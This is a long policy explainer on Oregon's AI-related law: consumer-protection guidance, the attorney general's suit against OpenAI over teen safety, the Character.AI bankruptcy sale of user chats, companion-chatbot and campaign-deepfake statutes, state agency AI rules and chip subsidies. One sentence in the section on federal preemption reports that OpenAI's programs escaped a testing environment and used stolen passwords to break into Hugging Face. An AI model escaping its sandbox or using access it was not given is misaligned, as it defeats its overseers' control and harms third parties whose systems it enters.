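# Oregon's AI Policy: Consumer Protection, Campaign Deepfakes, Chips and Data Centers

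## Checking a company's AI product against Oregon consumer law

Oregon has no general statute on artificial intelligence. A company that sells an AI product there, or uses one on its customers, must follow laws that the legislature wrote for other purposes and a handful of narrow acts that each cover a single use of AI. A bill to create a standing AI commission failed. Attorney General Dan Rayfield enforces consumer protection and privacy law, Secretary of State Tobias Read enforces Senate Bill 1571, on AI in campaign advertising, and Governor Tina Kotek oversees the state agencies that use AI. The Public Utility Commission (PUC), which sets rates for investor-owned electric utilities, decides how those utilities charge data centers for power. Oregon also has a stake in the industry through Intel's chip factories around Hillsboro, west of Portland, and the data centers on its grid.

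For most companies, the attorney general's guidance is the first thing to check. On December 24, 2024, in her last days in office, Rayfield's predecessor Ellen Rosenblum issued five pages of guidance for businesses, the Oregon Department of Justice's *What you should know about how Oregon's laws may affect your company* (2024). She argued that existing law already covers AI, and the document works fairly well as a checklist. As an example, suppose a landlord buys a tenant-screening tool that reads applications, credit files and eviction records and gives each applicant a score. A chatbot on the landlord's website answers questions and takes the applications.

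### Four laws and one screening tool

The Unlawful Trade Practices Act (UTPA) is Oregon's main consumer protection law. It bans listed kinds of misrepresentation and unconscionable selling tactics, and a misrepresentation can consist of words, conduct or a failure to disclose. Known defects are the first thing to check. A vendor who knows, or has reason to know, that its product regularly generates false information must tell purchasers and users. If the screening tool keeps attributing one person's eviction to someone else with the same name, and the vendor has seen the complaints, saying nothing may be a violation. Dealing only with the landlord may not protect the vendor either. Rosenblum's lawyers wrote that a misrepresentation may be actionable even when the company did not make it directly to the consumer.

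Advertising claims must also be checked. "Free of bias" describes a characteristic of the product, so it must be true. The same provision covers chatbots that pose as humans, so the landlord may not name the bot "Julia from the leasing office" and let applicants think it is a person. Fake tenant reviews written by AI can also violate the act, as can an AI-generated video of a celebrity who never endorsed the building. A separate rule on price reductions covers a "this week only" discount that the software advertises again every week.

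Landlords also use software to set rents. During a declared emergency, such as after a wildfire, a business may not charge an unconscionably excessive price for essentials such as lodging, and having an algorithm set the price based on market demand is no defense. The looser ban on unconscionable tactics covers a company that knowingly lets customers enter a transaction that brings them no material benefit. Charging an application fee to people whom a screening tool will automatically reject seems close to violating that ban.

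The Oregon Consumer Privacy Act (OCPA) gives people rights over personal data that companies hold. It applies both when the vendor trains the model and when the landlord runs an applicant through the tool. A vendor that trains on personal data must disclose this in a clear privacy notice. For sensitive data, such as immigration status or a health condition, it must first get explicit consent. Buying the data set from another company doesn't remove these duties, because the buyer may itself become a "controller", the act's term for whoever decides why and how to process the data, with the same duties as the original collector. A vendor with years of old applications on file can't start training on them just by rewriting its privacy notice. It must get affirmative consent for the new use, give people a way to withdraw that consent, and stop processing their data within 15 days if they do.

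The guidance is vague about how these rights apply once a model has been trained on someone's data. An applicant can ask the vendor to delete her file, but the model may already have learned from it. The Oregon Department of Justice wrote that companies "must consider how to respect those rights". The guidance leaves open whether that means retraining the model or only removing the file from a database.

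Rental applicants may opt out of profiling used in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and the guidance gives housing as an example. The company must also complete a data protection assessment before the profiling begins. Two limits in the OCPA narrow these protections considerably. The act applies only to companies that handle the data of at least 100,000 Oregonians a year, or 25,000 if a quarter of their revenue comes from selling data, so it covers a national vendor but not most landlords. It also exempts much of what credit-reporting agencies and their customers do under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, which covers many tenant-screening reports. A landlord outside the OCPA must still keep its own privacy promises, because misleading people about data practices is deceptive under the UTPA.

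Under the Oregon Consumer Information Protection Act, whoever holds personal information must safeguard it and, after a breach, may have to notify consumers and the attorney general. Rental applications contain Social Security numbers and bank details, so the duty applies to the landlord as well as the vendor.

The fourth law, the Oregon Equality Act, forbids discrimination by race, religion, sex, disability and other listed traits in housing and public accommodations. A tool trained on decades of biased rental decisions can reproduce that bias without anyone intending it. This can still be illegal, because Oregon's housing statutes allow a court to find a violation when a policy that looks neutral harms a protected group more than people in general. The statutes also forbid discrimination by source of income, which the guidance doesn't list. That category may matter most for tenant screening,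 because a model can easily learn to give lower scores to applicants who pay with housing vouchers.

A rejected applicant's chances depend heavily on who may sue. Under the UTPA, the attorney general or a district attorney can seek penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rosenblum Sues TikTok for Violating Oregon Consumer Protection Laws*. A consumer who has lost money or property can also sue, for the actual loss or $200, whichever is greater. Only the attorney general can enforce the OCPA, with penalties of up to $7,500 per violation, so an applicant whose opt-out the vendor ignores can do little beyond complaining to the state. The attorney general can pursue violations of the data security law through the UTPA. For discrimination, an applicant can file a complaint with the Bureau of Labor and Industries, the state's civil rights agency,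 or go straight to court and sue for damages.

### Where the checklist is weak

The guidance does not bind courts, and a judge could read any of the statutes more narrowly. It says it is meant to help businesses and is not legal advice for any particular situation. Most of its examples say that a company "may" violate the law.

The guidance has an odd definition of AI. In a footnote, Rosenblum's lawyers decline to define the term precisely and use it for new products that pass the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal for judging whether a machine's behavior is indistinguishable from a human's. The landlord's chatbot might pass, but the screening tool can't take the test because it only returns a number. Yet the lawyers give the screening of lease applications as an example of AI in use. They also describe machine learning as unpredictable, with many possible outputs for one input. That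 describes ChatGPT fairly well, but not a typical scoring model, which gives the same applicant the same score every time and can be consistently wrong. These flaws make little legal difference because, under the guidance's own reasoning, the four laws apply to misrepresentation, data handling and discrimination whatever the technology.

The slip in the discrimination example matters more to a reader who wants to comply. The example describes a rental management company whose "AI mortgage approval system" denies loans to qualified applicants from certain neighborhoods or ethnic backgrounds, but rental managers don't approve mortgages. It seems to combine a landlord's case with a bank's, so the only passage that should show landlords what a discriminatory screening tool looks like doesn't quite do so.

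### The suit against OpenAI

On November 17, 2026, Rayfield's department took the consumer protection part of the theory to court, suing OpenAI in Multnomah County Circuit Court a month after eight other states had filed their own suits. According to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026), the 53-page complaint accuses the company of violating the UTPA by presenting ChatGPT as safe for children while knowing it lacked guardrails to protect them. State lawyers called the violations "willful" and the outcome unconscionable. Under the UTPA, civil penalties depend on willfulness, and unconscionable tactics are a separate category. The allegations closely match Rosenblum's checklist, including undisclosed defects and false claims about what a product can do.

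OpenAI accepts users from the age of 13 with a parent's consent, but the state alleges that it often fails to confirm that consent. In August 2026 the company announced ChatGPT for Teens, with parental notifications for dangerous chats. Much of the state's case against that version draws on tests by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, published in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. The testers ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch and rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. They wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts, and no alert reached the parent. Some protections held, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay.

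Megaw (2026), in *Oregon Says ChatGPT's Teen Safety Tools Don't Work, Seeks Over $2 Billion*, also reported that accounts registered to adults did not reliably switch to teen protections even when testers said they were 13. On 201 prompts that called for a crisis or medical resource, ChatGPT offered one 74% of the time. It named a crisis hotline in 23% of cases and encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult in 94%. Accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations did trigger alerts, so the alert system was not switched off. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts.

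An advocacy group ran these tests on prompts it chose, so they cannot show how often real teenagers encounter a failure. That limitation matters less for a misrepresentation claim, where the state has to show that the product lacked qualities OpenAI claimed for it. An alert that fails on a dozen fresh accounts is decent evidence of that, since new customers also start with fresh accounts. The tests are much weaker evidence of how much harm Oregonians suffered.

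Oregon's damages claim against OpenAI depends on proving harm. *AG Rayfield Launches "Keeping Kids Safe" Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026), the department's announcement, describes the case as a "$2.035 billion legal action". OPB and Megaw both report that figure as the minimum damages claim, and Megaw adds that the state also seeks civil penalties for each willful violation. At the $25,000 maximum, 10,000 violations would add $250 million. Neither news report explains how the state arrived at the damages figure. Rayfield told OPB that the suit arose from incidents across the country and a concern that technology is outpacing consumer protection, and that no specific incident in Oregon had prompted it. It will be hard to prove a two-billion-dollar loss to one state on that basis.

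The state is also seeking an injunction, which may matter more to parents than the damages. It would require stronger age checks, protection against harmful interactions, and clearer warnings about emotional dependence, self-harm, disordered eating and violence. Parental controls and alerts would have to work as advertised. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company would keep working with experts and building safeguards, and that it favored policies "that apply to the entire AI industry and not just one company."

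### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Rayfield's other large case began in a Delaware bankruptcy court. Character.AI runs a platform on which users talk to invented personas, including cartoon characters and self-described therapists. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, while losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Its most sensitive asset was years of users' private conversations. *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that on October 14 Oregon and other states filed a notice in the case, asking for protections for children and consumers in any sale.

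The opening bid of $10 million came from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed in Delaware one day before Character.AI put it forward, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026). Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge let the bid proceed only on condition that the backer be named. The backer was the New York investment firm Octave Advisors.

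On November 23 the states objected to the sale itself. According to Duncan's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), the platform held the chats of more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million whose users had registered as minors. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) gives the coalition's reasons. The proposed terms would not require the buyer to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honor requests to delete data, and would let it resell the data. Yet Character.AI had told users that it would not sell their personal information. The files also link each chat to a profile and an IP address, and include risk scores for users the company had flagged. According to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*,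 42 attorneys general joined the objection, from 41 states and the District of Columbia.

Oregon could not apply its own statutes directly here, because a federal bankruptcy judge controls the sale, but state law can still affect whether the judge approves it. Where a bankrupt company's privacy policy forbids the transfer of personal data, federal bankruptcy law lets a judge approve a sale that departs from the policy only if no one has shown that the sale would break other laws. A state could raise laws such as the OCPA's ban on new uses of data without consent and the UTPA's ban on breaking privacy promises.

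The auction took place on December 1. Smirks and Pangs won the app, brand, AI models and user data with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a separate $20 million license to some of the technology, without the chat histories. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that this was a sale to a data buyer and said that no accounts or data of users under 18 would go to Smirks and Pangs. If the final terms match, the states will have most of what they wanted for children, except for those who registered as adults. About 19 million other accounts would still go to the buyer. For those accounts, the company offers the buyer's commitment to "high safety and privacy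 standards", which is much weaker than the binding duty the states asked for. Judge Brendan Shannon has set a hearing for December 7 and 8, and the company hopes to close the sale by about December 31.

### Companion chatbots from January 2027

On that schedule, the new owner would run the platform for one day before Oregon's first law written for such products takes effect. *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), which the Oregon Legislative Assembly passed in March, applies from January 1, 2027. It covers AI companions, which are systems designed to simulate a sustained, human-like relationship with the user. A system qualifies only if it remembers earlier sessions and uses them to personalize the exchange, asks unprompted questions on emotional topics, and keeps up a dialog about personal matters.

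The operator must post a clear notice that the companion isn't human if a reasonable person would think it was. To offer a companion in Oregon, an operator must have a protocol for detecting expressions of suicidal or self-harming intent and preventing replies that encourage them, and must publish it on its website. At a minimum, the companion must refer the user to the national 988 crisis line, or to a youth line if the operator identifies the user as under 25. The operator must draw on clinical expertise to decide what happens if the user continues to express such intent, and must publish the number of referrals each year. Common Sense's 23% figure for hotlines gives a rough idea of how far chatbots are from meeting the referral requirement, although its test prompts were not all about suicide and OpenAI may dispute that ChatGPT is a companion.

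More duties apply once an operator knows or has reason to believe that a user is a minor. The companion must disclose that it is artificial and suggest a break at least every three hours. The operator must take reasonable measures to stop the companion from claiming to be human, simulating romantic interest or producing sexually explicit images. The law also forbids rewards designed to maximize time online and messages that feign loneliness or distress when a child tries to leave.

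A person who suffers a loss or other injury from a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and the court may award attorney fees. Individuals cannot sue under the OCPA, and this is the largest difference between the two laws. The act does not define what counts as one violation. If every missed three-hour reminder counts, a heavy user's claim grows quickly. The act gives the attorney general no new penalty, but it preserves other remedies, so he can still use the UTPA.

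Businesses can object that the definition may reach ordinary customer-service bots. The act exempts software that operates "solely" for customer service, productivity, education and certain other purposes, which is a strict test for products that increasingly do several things at once. The worry is far-fetched for the landlord's leasing bot, which answers questions about rent and pets and which nobody designed to simulate friendship. A pharmacy's assistant that remembers its customers and asks, unprompted, how they have been coping is a closer case. ChatGPT is too. OpenAI can argue that it built a general tool, but a general tool has no sole purpose, and Oregon already alleges that the company designed ChatGPT to feel human and foster emotional dependence.

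House Bill 2748 of 2025 is narrower still, barring AI systems and other nonhuman agents from using nursing titles such as "registered nurse".

### Room for the states

All of this depends on Congress not overriding state law. Federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, has threatened state AI rules since at least December 2025, when President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The order also called for a federal law to override many of them, though it proposed to spare state child-safety laws. On September 25, 2026, Rayfield joined a bipartisan group of attorneys general in a letter to congressional leaders. The letter followed a summer in which OpenAI's programs got out of a testing environment and used stolen passwords to break into the developer site Hugging Face, according to *Attorney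 General Rayfield Urges Congress to Set Safety Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026). Rayfield asked for real federal safety standards "without tying the hands of states that are ready to act."

A federal statute overriding state AI laws would threaten SB 1546 more than the UTPA. SB 1546 names artificial intelligence in its title and regulates only AI, so such a statute could easily override it unless Congress exempted child safety. The suit against OpenAI rests on the UTPA, which is a general law against deceiving customers. Congress would have to write a much broader statute to keep Oregon from applying the UTPA to a chatbot.

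## Using AI in campaign ads and in state agencies

The Unlawful Trade Practices Act governs trade and commerce, so it does little about a candidate who posts a fake video of an opponent. Oregon deals with that through Senate Bill 1571, which took effect when Governor Kotek signed it on March 27, 2024. The bill lets campaigns use deepfakes, which are realistic but false images or recordings of real people, if they label them. It passed the Senate 23 to 7. The day before that vote, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Oregon Senate passes bill cracking down on campaign deepfakes* (2024), a political consultant admitted to being behind a robocall in which a fake Joe Biden told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary.

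### The steps a campaign must take

The Oregon Legislature's *SB 1571* (2024) applies to any "campaign communication", meaning one that supports or opposes a clearly identified candidate or ballot measure. It does not use the spending threshold that Oregon election law sets elsewhere for some communications, so it covers a volunteer's five-dollar video about a county race as well as a television campaign for governor.

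Next, the campaign must check whether the ad contains "synthetic media", meaning an image, audio or video of a person that someone has intentionally manipulated, with AI "or similar digital technology", to make something realistic but false. A reasonable person would have to believe that the result shows a real individual's appearance, speech or conduct, although the events never happened. It must also give a reasonable person a materially different impression from the "unaltered, original version". Brightening a dim photograph doesn't require a label.

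An ad that meets both parts must state that the image or recording "has been manipulated". The act doesn't prescribe exact wording or require the label to mention AI.

Several exemptions leave the duty with the campaign rather than the companies that carry its ads. Internet services are exempt, as are stations and websites that a campaign pays to run the ad. A news broadcast may show a deepfake if it makes clear that there are questions about its authenticity. A newspaper or magazine may publish one with a statement that it doesn't accurately represent the candidate or ballot issue. Senator Kim Thatcher, a Republican from Keizer, had planned to vote for the bill but decided not to after reading this last condition closely. She objected to letting one official, the secretary of state, decide what represents a candidate correctly. The act also exempts satire, parody and impressions done without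 technology.

### An altered speech, a generated clip and a parody

Suppose a mayor says in a recorded speech that she opposes a new tax, and her opponent uses a voice-cloning tool to change "oppose" to "support". Listeners would believe she said it, and anyone can compare the clip with the recording, so the opponent must label the clip.

The opponent could also type a prompt and get a video of the mayor taking an envelope of cash in a parking garage. Viewers may well believe it, but there is no original version to compare it with. A defense lawyer could argue that the video fails the second part of the test because nobody "manipulated" an existing image. Oregon's rules of statutory construction help this argument because they bar judges from omitting words that the legislature put in.

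The state would answer that the definition also refers to manipulating media to "create" a false recording, and that the legislature is very unlikely to have meant to exempt the worst fakes. Senator Aaron Woods, the bill's sponsor, cited the Biden robocall in the floor debate, which was a fake recording, not an edited speech. The state probably has the better argument, but the text still has a gap, which the legislature could close by adding a few words to cover clips with no original. The secretary of state may adopt rules under the act, but those rules can't widen the statute.

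A parody of a mayor as a vampire draining the city treasury needs no label because no reasonable person would think it happened, and the act exempts satire anyway. A realistic clip that its maker calls a joke only after someone complains is harder to judge, since the act doesn't define satire.

### A label of any size

Michigan's law is more specific than Oregon's about how visible the AI disclosure must be. In print, it must be as large as most of the other text, and in a video it must stay on screen for at least four seconds, according to KLCC's *Oregon lawmakers consider regulating use of AI in campaign ads*. Colorado prescribes the disclosure's wording, according to the Kiowa County Press' *Colorado Senator Cathy Kipp submits first complaint under state’s deepfake disclosure law*. An Oregon campaign could apparently comply by showing the disclosure in small gray type during the last second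 of a video.

Public Citizen, a national advocacy group, wants to go further than Michigan by requiring lettering as large as the biggest text in a print ad and a label that stays up throughout a video. The practical case for this is strong because people scroll past videos, watch them without sound and share short excerpts, so a label at the end will miss many of the viewers it is meant for. Senator Woods told OPB that he hadn't considered how campaigns should present the disclosure and that a later session could settle it.

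### Complaints and penalties

Any Oregon voter can file a written complaint, but not anonymously. The deadline is 90 days after the election or the alleged violation, whichever is later, so complaints about the November 3, 2026 election are due by February 1, 2027. Election officials can also act without a complaint, generally for up to two years.

The secretary of state examines each complaint and, after deciding to investigate, normally has three business days to notify the accused. He can then ask a circuit court for an injunction without proving that the ad harmed anyone, and the court must give the case priority. The attorney general takes over when the case involves the secretary of state, a candidate for that office or their supporters. If the state proves a violation, the court must impose a penalty of up to $10,000. It must also award reasonable attorney fees to whichever side wins,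 including on appeal. These fees could easily exceed the penalty for a small campaign, and they make it risky for the state to bring a doubtful case.

The 2024 election did not really test the act. Before the May 2026 primary, a spokesperson for the secretary of state told a Bend newspaper that the office had received only a few requests for investigation since 2024, and that none had led to a penalty. According to The Source's *Deschutes County candidate accused of illegal AI fake out on campaign website*, the office had opened an investigation on April 29 into Brooke West, a candidate for county commissioner. A consultant for one of her opponents complained about two images on West's website. One showed her with two dogs in front of what looked like the Three Sisters mountains, and the other showed her at a housing construction site. The images flatter West, but the act covers support for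 a candidate as well as opposition. If a program generated the scenes from scratch, the case could also test the missing-original argument.

The other investigation concerns Jonathan Lockwood, who lost the Republican primary in the 5th Congressional District. One of his videos showed Representative Janelle Bynum and Governor Kotek, her eyes glowing red, menacing terrified children. It had more than 300,000 views on Facebook by early July. VanderHart (2026) reported in *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* that Lockwood denies breaking the law, calls it unconstitutional and points to the satire exemption. He has a good defense for that video. His most misleading post may have been another one, which appeared to show rioters swarming Trump supporters in Portland. That scene is much easier to believe, but the act covers only depictions of a real individual, so a fake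 riot with anonymous rioters may need no label.

The clearest case came two weeks before the general election, when a political action committee called Don't Rank Julia posted a photo of Julia Brim-Edwards, a candidate for Multnomah County chair, looking ashen and grim. OPB's *Did a Multnomah County opposition campaign violate state AI disclosure law?* (2026) found that the photo resembled a still from a 2023 television interview, with the same clothes and a similar backdrop, so this case, at least, seems to have an original for comparison. OPB also found that the photo's metadata read "made with Google AI". A donor to the committee replied that a volunteer had edited it "in Photoshop, not AI". That defense is weak because the act also covers similar digital technology. The committee could argue instead that a sour expression doesn't materially change what voters understand about a candidate.

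Acting quickly enough is a problem in all of these cases. The complaint against Lockwood arrived on May 15, four days before the primary, and Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026) reported in August that the investigation was still open. Don't Rank Julia took the photo off its website after a reporter called, but the photo was still on Instagram the next day. No penalty under the act had become public by early December 2026. An injunction is the only remedy that could stop a fake before people vote, and the state would have to seek it within days.

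Campaigns can also overuse AI labels. Rob Imhoff, running for the Deschutes County Commission, put up billboards that disclosed the use of AI. One showed a real picture of his opponent, Morgan Schmidt, at a 2020 protest, which she confirmed to OPB was genuine (*AI twist on attack ads stirs partisan debate*, 2026). Another showed an invented newspaper with her name in a headline about higher taxes. The act probably didn't require a label for the newspaper, since it wasn't a picture or recording of a person. A general "made with AI" notice can make voters doubt a real photograph without identifying which part is false.

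The Oregon Journalism Project retracted a story that had wrongly called a viral video of Washington County Commissioner Nafisa Fai a deepfake, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Oregon Democrats decried a deepfake* (2026). SB 1571 offers no remedy when someone calls a real video fake.

### What courts have done to other states' laws

Federal judges have struck down or restricted election deepfake laws in California, Hawaii and Montana, which are in the same federal circuit as Oregon. The rulings don't bind a judge in Portland, but a lawyer for someone like Lockwood would surely cite them.

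California's Assembly Bill 2839 restricted deceptive election content and allowed parody only with a label, in letters at least as large as the biggest text on screen. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody ad with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, sued. In October 2024 Judge John Mendez blocked nearly all of the act, leaving only a disclosure rule for audio messages. He found that the label would fill Kohls's screen and drown out the message. The next year he struck the act down on First Amendment grounds. His finding about the label is a problem for Public Citizen's proposal, which uses the same measure of size. Oregon's vague rule gives voters weak protection, but it is easier to defend in court.

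The Hawaii case concerned a law against recklessly distributing "materially deceptive media" that risked harming a candidate. On January 30, 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park held it unconstitutional in a suit by the satirical site The Babylon Bee. *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) noted that a disclaimer did not make the law constitutional. Park found that the law discriminated by content and by speaker, according to The Washington Times (2026). In *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, Calvert (2026) welcomed the ruling as a victory for satirists over an overly broad law with criminal penalties. Oregon's act exempts satire and carries only civil penalties, which should help it. But like Hawaii's law, it applies only to speech about elections and treats speakers differently, in its case by exempting broadcasters and newspapers.

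Montana's law is closer to Oregon's because it required disclosures. *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Judge Susan Watters barred the state from enforcing it against one political committee and the former legislator who coordinates its ads. Her order protects only them and is not a final ruling. According to *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (MediaPost, 2026), the law applied to negative ads, which let opponents attack it as favoring one viewpoint. Oregon avoided that problem by covering both positive and negative ads.

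The US Supreme Court has generally accepted disclaimers about who paid for an ad, so Oregon's act is more likely to survive a court challenge than a ban would be. But its label is harder to defend than a funding notice because it makes speakers describe their own message as manipulated. Oregon's constitution also protects expression more strongly than the First Amendment in some respects, and a defendant could rely on both.

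Oregon law treats sexual deepfakes much more harshly. House Bill 2299 of 2025 extended the crime of disseminating intimate images without consent, ORS 163.472, to digitally made or altered images. A first offense is a misdemeanor that can bring jail time. Separate provisions cover AI-generated sexual images of minors, according to Recording Law's *Oregon Deepfake Laws*. A label would be useless here because someone has still humiliated the victim without her consent, even when every viewer knows the picture is fake.

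### Rules for the state's own AI

Most of the internal rules that Oregon's agencies follow for AI come from the executive branch. On November 28, 2023, Kotek signed Executive Order 23-26, which created an advisory council to recommend how state government should use the technology. Terrence Woods, the state chief information officer, chaired it. The other members included the state's chief data officer, its cultural change officer, an agency representative and two legislators, Senator Daniel Bonham and Representative Daniel Nguyen. Kotek could appoint eight more from groups such as community organizations, universities and local governments. The seat for her Racial Justice Council was still vacant in April 2025, according to Woods's *Recommended Action Plan* (2025), although equity was one of the advisory council's main concerns.

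After nine full meetings and 18 subcommittee meetings, the council delivered its plan on February 11, 2025. The Oregon State Government Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council's *Final Recommended Action Plan* (2025) contains 12 principles and 74 recommendations, which state staff condensed into five areas of action:

- governance, with human oversight of AI systems
- privacy
- security
- technical standards for buying, building, testing and auditing AI
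- workforce training

The principles are uneven. The one on "Equity and Representation" is about explaining decisions clearly, as is the next one. The task lists are more useful because they give each task a responsible official and a deadline. For example, the chief technology officer was to publish an inventory of how agencies use AI within six months. A policy requiring human sign-off on high-risk uses, such as those affecting civil rights or access to benefits, was due within a year, and an annual public report was due within 18 months.

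Under interim guidance of June 7, 2024, an agency had to consult its assistant state chief information officer and submit an IT investment form before any AI purchase, proof of concept or pilot (Terrence Woods, *Oregon State Government Artificial Intelligence Council Update*, 2024). New guidance in September 2025 made Woods's office, Enterprise Information Services, responsible for reviewing and approving every AI system and use in the executive branch.

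Blosser (2025), in *AI in the Oregon Executive Branch*, described to legislators how state agencies could use AI as of November 2025. Every state employee could use Microsoft's Copilot Chat, and agencies could approve a more advanced version of Copilot themselves. Tools that write code or let an agency build its own AI agents needed central review. Employees could enter only data classified as "published" or "limited", and a person had to check AI-generated content before using it. The data limit is probably the stronger safeguard, because an agency that can't put confidential case files into a model will find it hard to let the model decide who gets benefits. Early uses were internal, such as Eligibot, a tool for searching policies and rules at the state's health and human services agencies.

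The state has therefore carried out some of the plan, including central review, limits on data, human checking and basic training. Staffing has gone more slowly. The plan asked for at least ten new positions, including separate leaders for AI and privacy, but in September 2025 the state gave both jobs to Nik Blosser, as chief privacy officer and AI strategist. Blosser told legislators that an earlier privacy report's recommendation to give the privacy officer authority and a budget in statute was still relevant. The council had warned that existing resources couldn't cover all the work at once, and it wanted a progress report in time for the 2027–29 budget. There is little evidence that the state has carried out the costlier recommendations, such as regular equity audits.

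The legislature added one firm restriction in 2025 with House Bill 3936, which bars AI from certain vendors on state computers and networks. It builds on a 2023 law against products from companies that lawmakers considered security risks, including Huawei, Kaspersky and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Agencies can apply the rule easily because it depends on who made the product. It does not address biased or inaccurate tools from approved American companies, which are the more likely problem for someone applying for benefits.

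Lawmakers have been less willing to create a permanent body to study AI. House Bill 4153 of 2024 set up a temporary task force to identify terms and definitions that future bills could use. In the same session, senators replaced SB 1571's definition of artificial intelligence with one of synthetic media, according to *SB 1571 A Staff Measure Summary* (Porter, 2024). House Bill 3592 of 2025 would have created a standing AI commission, which could have followed AI across the whole state, including private companies, but the bill died in committee. The governor's council advised only on state government, and its website is now an archive.

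## Using public money and land to keep chip factories in Oregon

Oregon's legislature, which let the AI commission die, has been much more generous to chipmakers. In 2023 it set aside $240 million for them and gave Governor Kotek temporary power to open farmland to their factories. Intel won more than half of the money the state awarded and has since cut thousands of jobs in Oregon.

### What Intel does in Hillsboro

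Intel has its headquarters in California, but it develops the manufacturing process for each new generation of chips in Hillsboro. Engineers at a factory there called D1X adjust the manufacturing steps until enough of the chips on each silicon wafer work. Other Intel sites then use the process to make chips in volume. Arizona makes the generation called 18A, and Ohio is to make the next one, 14A. NIST's *Intel Corporation (Oregon)*, a summary from the federal institute that houses the national chip subsidy program, describes Hillsboro as one of three places in the world where companies develop leading-edge processes. The other two are presumably TSMC's base in Taiwan and Samsung's in South Korea.

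Hillsboro was also due to receive the first High-NA EUV machine in late 2023, according to Intel. EUV machines print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, which has a very short wavelength. The smallest detail they can print is proportional to that wavelength divided by the numerical aperture (NA), which measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. High-NA machines raise the NA from 0.33 to 0.55, which makes that detail about 40% smaller. Intel confirmed in October 2026 that it would use them for volume production in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona*.

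For now, Hillsboro's importance to the supply of AI chips rests on Intel's Xeon processor and on the chance that Intel catches up with TSMC, which Nvidia and most other designers of AI chips rely on to make them. Intel's own AI chips have sold poorly. Its main contribution to AI is the Xeon, a general-purpose processor that works alongside AI chips in data centers. Intel's factories could in principle give other designers a second supplier, but that business is still weak. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* that Intel's manufacturing arm lost $1.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and that its work for outside customers was unfinished.

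### The task force and the Oregon CHIPS Act

In January 2022 Intel announced a $20 billion factory in Ohio. Oregon's leaders formed a semiconductor task force three weeks later, The Columbian reported. Its chairs were Senator Ron Wyden, then-Governor Kate Brown and Maria Pope, the chief executive of Portland General Electric. In *Oregon Semiconductor Competitiveness Task Force Report*, Wyse (2022) told legislators that the aim was to win $40 billion of an expected $280 billion in national investment. Each billion would bring 7,000 jobs, mostly in construction, and $44 million in state and local taxes. On those figures, $40 billion would yield nearly $1.8 billion in taxes.

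The task force's report called for changes to land use, taxes, job training and environmental regulation, according to OPB (2022). The finding about land later caused the most trouble. The task force wanted two sites of about 500 acres each for a factory or research campus, but consultants had found none, according to slides presented to the Oregon Legislature.

Senate Bill 4, the Oregon CHIPS Act, followed in April 2023. It provided $210 million, according to the Oregon Governor's Office (*Governor Tina Kotek Signs Oregon CHIPS Act into Law*). Of this, $190 million was for grants and loans to companies, $10 million for university research, and $10 million for preparing industrial land. Lawmakers later added $50 million for companies. Applicants had to seek money under the federal CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 as well, because the state wanted its own money to attract the much larger federal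 sums.

According to a presentation to the Oregon Legislature, a company could justify a grant in either of two ways. It could generate $1.25 million in state and local revenue for every $1 million it received, or $1.5 million if the agreement ran for more than five years. The company could instead commit to creating jobs in Oregon, at least 65% of them permanent and full-time, with average pay no lower than the regional median income.

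Lawmakers also created a tax credit for semiconductor research in 2023, worth about $255 million according to NIST's *Oregon Semiconductor Industry* (2024). Companies with 3,000 or more employees, including Intel, could not get the refundable version, which pays out even when a company owes little tax.

### What Intel promised for $115 million

Sixteen companies asked the state for a total of $504 million, and it turned down only one, OPB (2023) reported. Together the applicants projected $43.8 billion of investment and 6,300 new jobs. Intel signed its contract on January 5, 2024. It got $115 million toward expanding its D1X factory and committed to adding nearly 2,600 jobs by early 2029, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Intel finalizes $7.9 billion in federal subsidies for scaled-back expansion* (2024).

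That comes to about $44,000 of state money per promised job, which is cheap for jobs that pay around $100,000 a year. But by the end of 2024, the state had far fewer jobs than it had paid for. The Oregon CHIPS Program's *Oregon CHIPS Biannual Report #2* credits Intel's project with 424 jobs by then, or about $271,000 of state money per job. Even that count is generous, because it doesn't subtract the 1,300 other jobs Intel was cutting in the same county that autumn.

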